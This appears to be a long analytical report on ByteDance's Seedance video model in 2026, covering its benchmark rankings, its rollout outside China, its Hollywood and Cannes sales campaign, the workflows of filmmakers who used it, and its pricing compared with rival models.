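Tests like these use only a handful of prompts, so one lucky or unlucky run can change the ranking. They are more useful for identifying how a model fails than for ranking it. Testing long-form consistency would require giving each model the same five-minute script, letting an editor choose from a fixed number of takes, and showing the finished scenes to viewers who don't know which model made them. No independent group appears to have done this in 2026.

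### Rankings in November 2026

By November, Seedance had lost its lead on Arena. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in both of the site's video rankings on 5 November, according to DoNews. In the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家 put Seedance 2.0 sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth.

The older Seedance ranked ahead of version 2.5, but neighbouring places on Arena are often ties within the margin of error, so this doesn't show that the newer version was worse. Its main improvements, longer clips and more reference files, would also be nearly invisible in a vote between two short clips. Positions change fast, too. In early September IT之家 reported that Wan 3.0 had gone straight into the top three, and ten weeks later it was eighth.

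The score differences behind these ranks can be small. In a later snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, the ranking for clips without sound gave 1365 points to Gemini Omni Flash, an earlier Google model, 1346 to MiniMax's H3 and 1337 to Seedance 2.0. With a 28-point lead, about the same as Seedance's over Grok Imagine in April, Google's model should win 54% of comparisons with Seedance.

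H3 comes from the company that Disney, Universal and Warner are suing over Hailuo. It has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) noted in mid-November that an open-weights model was among the top three for quality, and that sound and clips of 15 to 30 seconds had become standard. Both features had helped set Seedance apart earlier in the year.

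SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, produced similar results in its image-to-video test of 23 October. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) lists MiniMax H3 at 71.46, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash at 67.38, Wan 3.0 at 66.63, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 at 65.79, Seedance 2.5 at 64.63 and Kling V3 Pro at 64.06. SuperCLUE treats scores less than a point apart as a tie, so Seedance and Kling shared a place.

Part of Seedance's low score came from its guardrails. SuperCLUE gave a model zero when it refused a task because the task showed a real person, ran too long or failed a content check. Seedance 2.5, Google's model and others lost points this way, so their averages for the clips they did produce must have been higher than the published scores. But a refusal is as useless to a filmmaker as an ugly clip, and ByteDance had more reason to make Seedance refuse requests after the studios' complaints.

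Kling 4.0 is harder to rank because SuperCLUE's list still had the older V3 Pro a week after Kling's maker, the Chinese video company Kuaishou, opened the new version to all users on 15 October. Kling 4.0 generates 30-second clips and 4K output, so it matches two of Seedance 2.5's main selling points. The spring scores are the best guide to HappyHorse, and they put it level with Seedance 2.0.

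## The sales campaign in Los Angeles and Cannes, April to July 2026

Most Americans had only just got access to Seedance 2.0 when Arena's voters preferred it to Google's Veo in early April. ByteDance had opened the model to foreign users region by region, adding the United States late. The company's Hollywood campaign began ten days after the American release with an evening event in Santa Monica, and continued in May in Culver City and Cannes.

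### The release outside China

ByteDance took Seedance 2.0 abroad mainly through its video editor, CapCut, where only some paying users could try it at first. According to the dated log in CapCut's announcement *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), the rollout began in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. CapCut added countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East on 25 March, then Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April.

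Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether ByteDance had settled its dispute with the studios. It hadn't, so it was expanding while still under threat of a lawsuit. "Quietly" is also a strange word for a rollout that CapCut announced on X, given how many people use the app. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives CapCut more than 400 million monthly users, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives it 736 million on mobile alone.

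ByteDance relaunched the model with more guardrails than it had in February. It hired an outside firm to look for ways around them, a practice called red-teaming, and put an invisible watermark in the output to trace clips after people shared or altered them. CapCut also checks generated clips before showing them to the user. However, The Next Web cited tests in which creative prompts got past the filters and produced figures that strongly suggested a real person or protected character without quite copying one.

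BytePlus, which sells ByteDance's models to businesses abroad, opened its API in more than 100 countries but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. BytePlus refused realistic human faces as source material, but approved customers could use a library of more than 10,000 virtual people or the face of a real person who had given explicit permission. The second option matters for film because producers usually want to show the actors they have hired.

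American companies also sold Seedance. Adobe offers it in Firefly, its service for generating images and video. Runway, an American start-up competing with ByteDance for Hollywood's business, added Seedance to its platform, presumably because it would rather earn something from a rival's model than lose the customer.

### When American users got access

Press reports conflict about when Americans could use Seedance 2.0, mostly because they describe different sellers. BytePlus excluded American businesses when it opened its API. Runway at first offered the model only on its Unlimited plans and to Enterprise accounts outside the United States, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 is Now on Runway*. CapCut's American release on 7 April was a separate decision. The company warned that the model might take some time to reach everyone, No Film School reported, so some paying Americans probably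 had to wait.

Some Americans may have got access to Seedance a few days earlier through Higgsfield, an American platform that offers many companies' video models. Briefly's *China's insane video AI model is now available in the U.S*, which was on its site by 4 April, told readers to sign up there. But a Higgsfield page says that Seedance "is only available through business email verification for all regions except US and Japan". That could mean that Americans didn't need a business address, or couldn't use the model at all. The second reading is more likely for a page written in March, because Japan and the United States were also the last two countries in CapCut's log. Higgsfield could have opened Seedance to Americans between writing that page and 4 April.

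The safest date for Seedance's American release to ordinary paying users is 7 April. The date for businesses that wanted the API is less clear, but by 17 April a company calling itself BytePlus's official American reseller was giving out accounts at a launch party in Santa Monica. The Los Angeles Times wrote that Seedance launched in the United States at that event, although CapCut had already been selling the model to Americans for ten days.

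### OpenAI's withdrawal of Sora

On 24 March, a day before CapCut's first expansion, OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator Sora. It shut the app on 26 April and the API on 24 September. The Next Web reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites an estimate that the service cost $1 million a day to run. OpenAI was moving computing power to coding and business products.

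Disney's three-year deal with OpenAI, which would have let Sora's users make clips with more than 200 Disney characters, also ended. The Next Web lists the deal's collapse among the events before Sora's closure, but the closure alone would have ended it, since Disney had licensed its characters for use in Sora.

ByteDance lost a famous American competitor, Sora, just as it was preparing to sell in the United States. This probably had only a modest effect on film production, because Sora was mainly a consumer app and its Disney licence was for fans' clips rather than for making Disney's films. Sora 2 Pro had also done much worse than Seedance in ByteDance's tests. A director choosing a tool in April could still consider Google, Runway and Luma, as well as the other Chinese models.

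### The Santa Monica premiere and its host

According to the Los Angeles Times article in the Miami Herald, "a group linked to the Chinese government" hosted the Santa Monica event. The Los Angeles Times didn't name the group, but it was probably YoyWow, a marketing and distribution company from Shenzhen that works for Chinese state television.

The event took place on 17 April at Creator Space LA, a production studio with LED walls. The venue's press release, *Creator Space LA brings together industry leaders for an immersive AI showcase* (PRZen, 2026), names Rex Wong and Sylvia Hernandez as the studio's owners and YOYWOW Space Pte Ltd as the presenter of the premiere. YOYWOW Space's invitation, *Seedance 2.0 Official US Premiere & Showcase*, calls the company "the official BytePlus US reseller".

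Two people connect YOYWOW Space with the Shenzhen company or its business. Crystal Wu spoke on a panel that evening as a managing director of YoyWow, and YouTube's directory of service companies lists her as a co-founder of the Shenzhen company in its entry *Yoywow Co., Ltd*. Edmund Ooi, who welcomed the guests, co-founded YoyWow Space and helps connect Chinese and foreign content companies, according to Asia TV Forum's *Edmund Ooi*.

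YoyWow has a limited connection to the Chinese state through its clients, which include the state broadcaster CCTV and its film channel, along with commercial streaming services such as iQIYI and Bilibili. Shenzhen Daily's *Chinese films, TV series win hearts and screens overseas* (2024) reported that YoyWow had supported officially authorised overseas livestreams of the Spring Festival Gala, CCTV's New Year show. This is evidence that Chinese state media trust and pay YoyWow, but not that the government owns the company or directed the Seedance event. The newspaper may have been referring to another link.

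BytePlus took part openly. Terry Wang, its head of industry partnerships, gave the keynote with Mavlarn Tuohuti, a senior solutions architect. The fullest account is the organisers' press release, *Seedance 2.0 Premieres in Hollywood* (EIN Presswire, 2026). They put attendance at more than 600, while the registration page shows 405, though some guests may have come without registering. They also wrote that guests generated 2K video and heard a talk on 4K output. ByteDance's specifications for version 2.0 gave 720p as the maximum resolution, so either other software enlarged the footage or the organisers were describing something the model couldn't yet do.

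John Gaeta, who won an Academy Award for his work on *The Matrix*, called Seedance "the first model I've touched where the physics doesn't lie to you". ByteDance's tests don't support this claim very well, because everyday physics was one of the model's weak points. Gaeta knows the field, as he now leads creative AI at Escape.AI, but he was speaking at a sales event.

Another panel, on protecting intellectual property, consisted of Tuohuti (the supplier), Ooi (the reseller) and Wong (the owner of the venue). They demonstrated face-blocking and character filters developed with the company Hollo.AI. The organisers wrote that representatives of studios and talent agencies were in the audience, but named none. No studio lawyer or performers' representative sat on the panel.

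In a contest on the afternoon before the premiere, 80 people made 23 short films in about four hours. The winner was *DEEP*, by Vienna Thurlbeck, Maria Haras and Jad-Addon Hall. According to the newsletter Syndicate, each participant got a free Seedance 2.0 Pro account loaded with credits, and Seedance websites would feature all the films. The organisers therefore got 23 films to advertise Seedance in exchange for computing time, and the participants got a screening in front of people who might hire them. The contest showed that small teams could finish a short film quickly, but it didn't test whether the model could keep a longer story consistent.

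### Jobs, credits, financing and the $2 million quote

Most of what is known about the rest of the campaign comes from one newspaper article. Techmeme's *How ByteDance is making Hollywood inroads with its Seedance video generator* credits Nilesh Christopher as the reporter. ByteDance wouldn't comment, and other sources support only parts of his account.

| Part of the campaign | Source | Other support |
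|---|---|---|
| Premiere in Santa Monica, 17 April | Los Angeles Times | The organisers' invitation and press releases |
| Hiring for 100 open jobs | Los Angeles Times, with no source named | No second source |
| Signing independent filmmakers and artists | Los Angeles Times, with no source named | No second source |
| Panels at AI on the Lot, May | Los Angeles Times | Rupert Wainwright met Seedance executives there, according to the same article |
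| Caviar party at Cannes | Los Angeles Times | No second source for the party, though Chinese media covered a ByteDance conference at the festival |
| Free monthly credits and unreleased features | Los Angeles Times, with no source named | CapCut mentions early tests with "trusted community members" |
| Talks about financing AI films | Los Angeles Times, with no source named | No second source |
| $2 million for unrestricted access | Jason Zada, a director | No second source |

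A newspaper can verify job advertisements and describe a party without quoting anyone, so the lack of a named source is no reason to doubt those items. The number of jobs is less informative, because Christopher doesn't say whether the 100 roles are mostly for salespeople in Los Angeles or, for example, engineers across the country.

The financing talks could be the most important item in the table. Selling software to a filmmaker earns a company more when the filmmaker generates more clips, but paying for the film also lets it influence which model the crew uses, and it may own part of the film. For an independent director, financing might be worth much more than a discount. But the article names no film, amount or partner, and private conversations often come to nothing.

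ByteDance gave its free credits to independent creators, filmmakers and studios built around AI. These "tastemakers" tested unreleased features, told the company what worked and used the model in their own projects. ByteDance got feedback from people who knew what a film shot needed, as well as finished work with Seedance's name attached.

Zada attributed the $2 million quote to high demand, but he didn't say how long the access would last or which restrictions it would remove. At $9 a minute, the price Artificial Analysis found for Seedance video with sound, $2 million would buy about 3,700 hours of footage. No studio needs that much for a film, so the price presumably covered something besides volume.

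If Zada's account is right, the wording of the offer matters more than the price. The offer might have covered priority over other customers, early access to new versions, or looser filters. A studio that owns Batman would have little use for a model whose filters block Batman, and it would need permission to upload its actors' faces. Giving a studio access to its own characters would be reasonable. Removing the filters altogether would also let it generate other studios' characters, which would be very awkward for ByteDance while those studios were threatening to sue.

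### What ByteDance showed at Cannes

"Shown at Cannes" can refer to the festival's official selection, its market or a company event in the town. The festival's programmers choose the official selection, which includes the films competing for the Palme d'Or. At the market, the Marché du Film, which runs alongside the festival, producers can book screenings to find buyers. Companies also hold parties and conferences in the town, which don't require selection by the festival.

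ByteDance was present at the Cannes market and at private events. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *AI模型进入全球影视工业链路* (2026) that eight films made partly with Seedance 2.0 screened at the festival. One was *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film by Higgsfield that premiered on 21 May. The newspaper doesn't distinguish the festival from its market, but 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* calls the *Hell Grind* showing a market screening. Tubefilter's May headline also placed ByteDance's films in the market.

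Two short dramas in vertical format, made with Seedance by the Chinese platform 触手AI, appeared in the showcase of the Fantastic Pavilion, the Cannes film market's section for genre films. Science and Technology Daily called this the first official Cannes screening of short dramas from China made entirely with AI. The Pavilion's organisers did select the dramas, so the claim has some basis, but readers could easily take it to mean that they were in the festival's official selection. A place there would have meant that programmers preferred them to hundreds of conventional films, whereas a market screening mainly shows that someone wants to sell them.

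ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, held its own conference during the festival. The Chinese director Jia Zhangke told the audience that Seedance 2.0 had made clear progress in keeping characters and spaces consistent from shot to shot. He compared adopting AI to a writer switching from pen and paper to a computer, and said he hoped to use the model to make a film about worlds the eye can't see.

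SEEN, a studio co-founded by the French director Luc Besson, used the conference to announce an AI animated film called *The Furious Five*, which Besson will direct. SEEN's chief executive, Guillaume Lacroix, said conventional animation takes four or five years. SEEN plans to film actors in ordinary surroundings and use the model to turn the footage into animation, without a green screen or a motion-capture stage (a studio where cameras track markers on an actor's body). This is a plausible use for a model that accepts video references. But in May it was still a plan, and Lacroix was comparing the known length of ordinary productions with the length he hoped for in one that SEEN hadn't finished.

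Duncan McWilliam, founder of the visual-effects company Outpost VFX, suggested using Seedance to show every department a version of the scene before shooting. On a conventional film, each department works from its own interpretation of the script and passes the result on, so some of the director's intention gets lost. The footage could be rough, and none of it would need to appear in the film. As a planning tool, though, Seedance would be a smaller business than the one ByteDance was advertising.

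### How Higgsfield made *Hell Grind*

*Hell Grind* is the best evidence from the campaign because Higgsfield later published the film's working records. The film had a budget of about $500,000, and every frame was generated with AI. 钛媒体 describes 115,446 generation records, more than a hundred folders of material and three documents explaining the method. That is about 1,200 generations per minute of finished film. Some were probably reference stills rather than takes, but even so, the crew must have discarded the great majority of what it generated.

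Because the model keeps no information between runs, the crew made a card for each character with three pictures: a close-up of the face and the whole body from the front and from behind. The crew then generated each character ten times in different poses and light, and accepted the card only if the character was recognisable every time.

Ten shots is a fairly small test. A card that worked in 90% of shots would still pass about a third of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The test would catch a bad card, but a mediocre one could easily pass and cause trouble later.

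The model didn't keep people's positions consistent between shots either. For each scene, the crew wrote a floor plan in plain text and pasted it into the prompt for every shot. The plan specified landmarks, left and right, the camera's position and a line the camera must not cross. Film crews usually keep the camera on one side of two actors so that they don't seem to swap places. The crew also opened each scene with a one-second wide view, without speech or action, to show where everyone was.

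To direct a performance, the crew described muscle movements, such as a jaw that tightens and lets go or a slow blink followed by two quick ones, and banned words like "sad" and "angry" from the prompts. They put dialogue only in the part of the prompt for sound, because otherwise the model tended to add gestures or a little laugh. Some prompts ran to 3,000 characters, compared with Ruairi Robinson's two lines.

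The work became much more efficient towards the end. One large fight scene in the middle of the film used 4,000 to 5,000 generations, while some late scenes needed only ten or twenty. The crew said this was because it had worked out its method only near the end of production. That is probably part of the reason, but a large fight is harder than most scenes, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

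These records qualify Jia's praise. Seedance could keep a character consistent through a feature, but a professional crew had to supply that consistency in every prompt. According to the records, the crew was still working out how to use the model when the film was nearly done, although Science and Technology Daily took the film as proof that AI could now make high-quality features on an industrial scale.

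Higgsfield had a commercial interest in publishing this material. It sells access to Seedance and software that organises the work, so it benefits from a story about a powerful model that needs a careful workflow. Along with the records, it released a tool that writes prompts according to the crew's rules. In *Best 5 Platforms to Access Seedance 2.0 in 2026*|Higgsfield, the company calls itself the only platform with an official ByteDance partnership, which seems to conflict with YOYWOW Space's description of itself as BytePlus's official reseller. But Higgsfield also included 14,593 records of work that it had to redo, which suggests that advertising was not its only purpose.

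### Zada, Wainwright and Cardoza

In May, Steven Schneider, who produced the low-budget horror hit *Paranormal Activity*, announced his first hybrid AI project, Jason Zada's horror film *Terrarium*. Zada told the Los Angeles Times that he would generate the film entirely with Seedance, but he also plans to shoot it first on a soundstage with real actors and decide later which parts to keep. The two statements are consistent if he meant that Seedance would be the only AI model used on the film.

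Zada writes, casts, prompts and edits at the same time. On an ordinary production these stages happen in sequence, because a new scene may require another set and another day with the crew. He is a member of the Directors Guild of America and says he will employ union actors, so his method still uses performers. It mostly threatens the work that normally follows the soundstage shoot, such as building locations and creating effects.

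SEEN's plan for *The Furious Five* also starts with filmed actors. The Pitt and Cruise fight did too, if Aron Peterson was right about the stuntmen. A director who works this way uses the model mainly for the surroundings, which is much easier to sell to a union crew than a film with no actors. But the guardrails on real faces could interfere with this method. Zada would need the exception for people who have given permission, or special access of the kind he described.

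Rupert Wainwright, whose film *Sebastian* is about a Roman saint, was at an earlier stage and by July had only met the sellers. He compared the technology to the moment when streaming a film to a television "finally became possible". A Roman setting is a good test of the pitch because crowds and vanished buildings are expensive to film, and the film doesn't need recognisable modern streets. Wainwright's enthusiasm is evidence that the campaign reached a working director, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do for him.

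Kavan Cardoza already had an audience for his fantasy series *The Chronicle of Bones*, which has about half a dozen storylines. He works alone and releases an episode of up to 30 minutes each month. The episodes average 3 million views, and his channel has 500,000 followers. Cardoza said that most filmmakers will use any tool, but that he had become completely dependent on Seedance because it kept his characters the same from shot to shot.

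Cardoza developed a character he calls "the last lost boy" from photographs of himself in a mask. He turned the photographs into a stylised figure first, so Seedance copies a fixed design instead of reinterpreting the photographs in every shot. Higgsfield's character cards use much the same idea, but Cardoza's version is small enough for one person to manage. He also doesn't need anyone else's permission, because he started with his own body.

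Three million views suggest that many people will watch a long AI story, but they don't show how much of the appeal comes from Seedance rather than Cardoza's writing or novelty. YouTube viewers also watch for free on small screens, so a studio would have to guess how many would buy cinema tickets.

### What the filmmakers' praise is worth

The Los Angeles Times doesn't say whether Zada or Cardoza receives free credits, or whether either is among the filmmakers ByteDance signed. A filmmaker who gets free computing time every month has a reason to stay friendly with ByteDance, and one with early access could lose it after complaining in public. Their praise may still be sincere, since a filmmaker might just as well have asked for credits because he already liked the model.

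The way ByteDance chose its speakers is a bigger problem. It gave access to keen users and invited sympathetic speakers, while people who tried Seedance and went back to ordinary filming had no reason to appear on a panel. Even if every speaker was honest, the audience would have heard an unusually favourable sample of opinion. Users who were given credits also had less reason to mind rejected takes, which are one of the first costs a paying customer would notice.

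Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a senior vice president at JioStar, a joint venture between Disney and India's Reliance Industries, praised Seedance's handling of camera directions, lighting and action, and its timeline-based prompting, which lets a filmmaker change a particular moment in a clip. He thought these made possible "a kind of spectacle filmmaking" that other models did slightly less well. His view agrees with Seedance's high scores for combat scenes in ByteDance's test and with the public votes. Peter Csathy, who advises entertainment companies on AI, said that AI-minded filmmakers saw Seedance as the most powerful video generator on the market. The spring votes give that opinion some support, though they put Alibaba's HappyHorse about level with Seedance.

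Cardoza's claim about consistent characters has less outside support, since the public votes compare single clips. His finished episodes and the *Hell Grind* records are better evidence than anything said in Santa Monica or at Volcano Engine's conference, because they involve long stories and many shots. They show that determined users could get consistent characters out of Seedance 2.0, but not whether doing so would have been harder with Kling or Veo.

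ByteDance also could not count on keeping the filmmakers it had won over. "We're not loyal," Zada said. "Whatever is the best, we're going to use it." Cardoza would find switching harder, because his process depends on Seedance reproducing an established cast, and a new model might slightly change all their faces mid-series.

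## What Seedance costs a filmmaker

The Los Angeles Times gave two prices for Seedance in its July 2026 article. Artificial Analysis put a minute of video with sound at $9, against $24 for Google's Veo. In the Miami Herald's version of the article, Jason Zada, the director of *Terrarium*, estimated that 15 seconds of high-definition video costs $5, which is $20 a minute. Seedance is 63% cheaper than Veo at $9 a minute and 17% cheaper at $20.

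### Why the two prices differ

Much of the gap is probably due to resolution. In late August, Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.0 at $9.07 a minute for 720p video. The firm's *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says it takes prices from the model maker's own API at 1080p "where offered". Google's Veo offered 1080p, so the July comparison was apparently between lower-resolution video from Seedance and higher-resolution video from Veo.

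ByteDance limited Seedance 2.0 to 720p at launch but seems to have added 1080p later. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* listed 1080p video at $22.45 a minute, only 6% below Veo's price. Fifteen seconds at that rate cost $5.61, close to Zada's estimate.

A reseller's markup would explain Zada's figure about as well. Higgsfield charged $0.30 a second for 720p video with sound, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, so 15 seconds cost $4.50, roughly twice ByteDance's own price. Zada didn't say where he bought his clips or at what resolution. ByteDance released version 2.5 after the article appeared, so he can't have been quoting that version's regular price.

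The comparison also used Google's most expensive video model. In August, Veo 3.1 Fast cost $9.00 a minute and Gemini Omni Flash cost $6.00. Gemini Omni Flash came out in May, and voters rated it almost as highly as Seedance, with 1,182 points to 1,191. If Google charged the same in July, an American filmmaker could already get comparable clips from an American company for less.

### How ByteDance charges

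ByteDance bills its API customers by the token, which here is a unit of video size. Pika's *Seedance 2.5*, a price page from a company that resells the model, gives the formula:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{width} \times \text{height} \times \text{frames per second} \times \text{seconds}}{1024}$$

A minute of 720p video (1280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames per second uses 1,296,000 tokens, so a price of $9.07 is $7.00 per million tokens. A minute at 1080p has 2.25 times as many pixels and costs $22.45, or $7.70 per million tokens. With the extra pixels and the 10% higher rate, 1080p costs about two and a half times as much as 720p. *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*, from Segmind, another reseller, shows the same 10% increase in the rate.

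The Chinese price is similar. In March, Volcano Engine charged 46 yuan ($6.40) per million tokens, or about $0.14 a second, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026).

Uploading a reference video can raise a filmmaker's bill even though it lowers the rate per token. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared* explains that ByteDance adds the length of the uploaded video to the length of the output and applies a minimum charge. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing* quotes BytePlus's examples for a five-second 720p clip from version 2.5, which costs $1.16 without video input, at $10.70 per million tokens, and between $1.24 and $4.84 with it, at $6.40 per million.

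Under this formula, the four still images of the lighthouse keeper's face, coat and pocket add nothing to the bill. If the director also uploads a ten-second video of someone climbing stairs, ByteDance bills the five-second shot as 15 seconds, and it costs $2.07.

BytePlus charges only for videos it generates successfully, according to CometAPI. A generation counts as successful if the model delivers a file, so the director still pays for a video with a mistake in it, such as a character's torn pocket moving to the other side.

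Large customers may pay a different price. A listing for the Seedance 2.0 API on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has no fixed tiers, and buyers privately agree on a volume of tokens and a price. The $2 million that Zada said ByteDance was quoting to studios would also have been a private price.

### The cost of a satisfactory minute

Generating every shot of a 95-minute film once would cost $855 at $9 a minute and $2,280 at $24. *Hell Grind* is that length. Nobody makes a film with only one take of each shot, so dividing the price by the chance that a take is good enough gives a more useful estimate.

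In ByteDance's own test of version 2.0, 67.18% of text-to-video clips were satisfactory for motion, 51.23% for following the prompt and 61.66% for aesthetics. If failures coincide as much as possible, every clip that follows the prompt well is also satisfactory in the other two respects, and the filmmaker needs 1.95 takes on average. If the three kinds of failure are independent, the chances multiply:

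$$\frac{1}{0.6718 \times 0.5123 \times 0.6166} \approx 4.7$$

A minute of satisfactory footage then costs about $18 to $42, and the footage for a 95-minute film costs about $1,700 to $4,000. At the 1080p price, the film's footage costs about $4,200 to $10,000.

This range is an illustration, and the true number could lie outside it. The result could be worse than if the failures were independent, because the clips with good motion might be the ones that ignore the prompt. That seems unlikely, but ByteDance hasn't published how often the failures overlap.

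By the same arithmetic, Veo would cost roughly $340 per usable minute, because only about 7% of its clips had satisfactory motion in ByteDance's test and a filmmaker would need about 14 takes for each good one. Seedance's higher quality would then save a filmmaker far more than its lower price does. However, Arena's voters preferred Seedance to Veo only about 61% of the time. ByteDance's raters may have used a standard that Seedance's clips usually met and Veo's often narrowly missed.

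The bigger problem is that the calculation treats each shot separately. A clip can be good in all three respects and still be unusable because the actor's face doesn't match the previous shot. 钛媒体 reports that the crew of *Hell Grind* generated more than 16,000 video clips and 10,000 images for the first 22 minutes, which used 253 shots. That is about 63 clips per shot, over 13 times the higher estimate of 4.7.

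CometAPI recommends that filmmakers save money by testing a shot at low resolution first, since version 2.5 costs less than half as much at 480p as at 720p. But Cao Yun, who works on an animated feature at a company in Hangzhou, told 钛媒体 that the same prompt can give a noticeably different result at a higher resolution. A shot that works in the test may fail in the final version, and the team then pays for both. Her company planned to make the film in 4K but had to settle for 1080p because of the cost. It now gives employees a computing allowance, and those who exceed it or produce nothing usable get worse performance reviews.

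### Budgets of films and serials

*Hell Grind* had a budget of about $500,000, or roughly $5,300 a minute. At Seedance's list prices, generating the video for the first 22 minutes at 720p would have cost about $12,000 if the discarded clips averaged five seconds, or about $36,000 if every clip ran to version 2.0's limit of 15 seconds.

At the same rate, the whole film would have cost about $52,000 to $157,000 to generate, or 10% to 31% of the budget. At 1080p, the higher figure would be about $390,000. Higgsfield resells Seedance and may have paid much less than the list price, but these figures are a better guide for a filmmaker than the $1,700 to $4,000 above because they include the clips a real crew threw away.

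The price per minute leaves out other costs, such as editing, sound, and the time of the people who write prompts and choose takes. Zada will also have to pay for a soundstage and union actors. Kavan Cardoza avoids the largest of these costs by working alone and without stars. He guessed that Brad Pitt would cost him $5 million to $20 million. Even the lower figure is ten times the whole budget of *Hell Grind*.

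In China, where makers of short dramas use Seedance every day, a live-action serial often costs 400,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $56,000 to $70,000). Imitating live action with Seedance can cut that by three quarters, according to 钛媒体, by saving on actors, locations and crew. One producer, whom the site calls Zhong Ming, makes ordinary AI serials for 50,000 to 80,000 yuan and longer widescreen productions for 200,000 to 300,000 yuan or more. He limits computing to a third of the total so that enough remains for salaries and profit.

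That limit leaves little room for rejected takes. A small subcontractor in Zhengzhou told 钛媒体 that it now gets about 500 yuan per finished minute, while clients expect the quality that 1,000 yuan used to buy. By the token formula, a minute of version 2.5 at 720p costs about 91 yuan at the list price. Under Zhong's rule, the company could afford fewer than two takes of each shot. So it uses version 2.5 only for the shots that impress clients, such as a character's first close-up, and makes the rest with version 2.0 or something cheaper.

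Conventional visual effects cost far more. DoNews' *Token成本算盘打响，Seedance开始驶向“五环外”* (2026) puts post-production on an effects blockbuster at $100 million to $200 million. The columnist gives no source, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. For a two-hour film, it would mean about $0.8 million to $1.7 million a minute, at least 150 times what a minute of *Hell Grind* cost.

A blockbuster's effects have to fit footage of real actors, pass many rounds of the director's corrections and look convincing on a large screen, so the ratio doesn't show that Seedance could do the same work for less than 1% of the price. The columnist supposes that AI might replace 15% to 20% of the work, which would save up to $40 million. He also thinks the model is too inconsistent over long stories to be widely used in such films.

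### Price changes from June to November 2026

ByteDance has cut the price of cheaper versions of Seedance while charging more for its best one. On 15 June it introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini at about 0.5 yuan a second for 720p, half the price of the standard version (王, *字节Seedance 2.0Mini版定价腰斩 视频生成打响B端价格战*). The version 2.5 API went on sale on 7 August (第一财经, *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务*, 2026) at 70 yuan per million tokens, which was 24 yuan, or 52%, more than version 2.0 at 720p (凤凰网科技, *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测*, 2026).

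Discounts followed within weeks. In a promotion with BytePlus, Pika cut the price of 1080p output from version 2.5 by 24% until 16 September. In the same month, a reseller told 钛媒体 that customers could get version 2.0 for as little as 55% of the list price and version 2.5 for 88%. Direct customers had to spend close to a million yuan a month to get the version 2.5 discount. These discounts in China were negotiated, and the figures come from unnamed people in the business. An independent filmmaker in Los Angeles is unlikely to get the same terms.

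The reseller blamed MiniMax's H3, the open-weights model released on 31 July. A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20% of the market's customers, mostly smaller ones, and said that Seedance's revenue had begun to fall. H3 cost about 0.1 yuan a second, while Seedance still cost more than 0.4 yuan after discounts.

A company can also run H3 on its own machines and pay almost nothing for each additional clip. One producer of AI dramas spent 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) on such a system. It found that finishing one clip, with repeated refinement, could take nearly two hours, and it kept buying Seedance.

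Artificial Analysis' prices per minute show how much the market changed in two months. The scores come from blind votes on clips with sound, each made from a starting image.

| Model | Late August | Late October | Score in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | $7.80 | $4.80 (768p) | 1140 |
| FLUX 3 Max | Not yet released | $2.55 (720p) | 1138 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Not listed | $34.12 | 1138 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | $6.00 | $9.12 (version 1.1) | 1132 |
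| Wan 3.0 | Not listed | $12.00 | 1127 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $9.07 (720p) | $22.45 | 1121 |
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $24.00 | 1028 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | $20.16 | $10.08 | 1000 |

The first five models in the table are tied within the margin of error, and Seedance 2.0 is tied with most of them. Seedance 2.5 costs 13 times as much as FLUX 3 Max and nearly four times as much as Google's model. Resolution distorts this comparison too, this time making Seedance look worse. At 720p, version 2.5 costs about $13.90 a minute, still more than five times the price of FLUX 3 Max. In August, CometAPI charged $6.00 a minute for Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and $13.86 for Seedance 2.5, both at 720p.

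ByteDance responded with Seedance 2.5 Flash, which it opened to API customers on 15 November. Flash costs $7 per million tokens, about a third less than the full version, according to 葉 (2026), in *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成*. It is limited to 720p and accepts fewer references, but it can still make 30-second clips. A minute of video costs $9.07 by the token formula, the same as version 2.0 cost in the summer. ByteDance says that Flash is better than version 2.0 at motion, sound and following prompts, so a filmmaker may now get better footage for the July price, though by November $9 a minute was no longer unusually cheap.

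### Whether ByteDance sells below cost

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that ByteDance isn't losing money on every Seedance clip, though a company its size could afford to do so to win customers from Google and Runway. ByteDance hasn't published what a minute of Seedance video costs it to generate, so there is no direct evidence.

Seedance sold at a premium in China in the first half of the year. 钛媒体 reported that even customers with annual contracts worth ten million yuan could hardly get a discount. ByteDance then priced the next version 52% higher and offered discounts only after a cheaper rival appeared. If ByteDance had been trying to buy market share, it would more likely have started with low prices.

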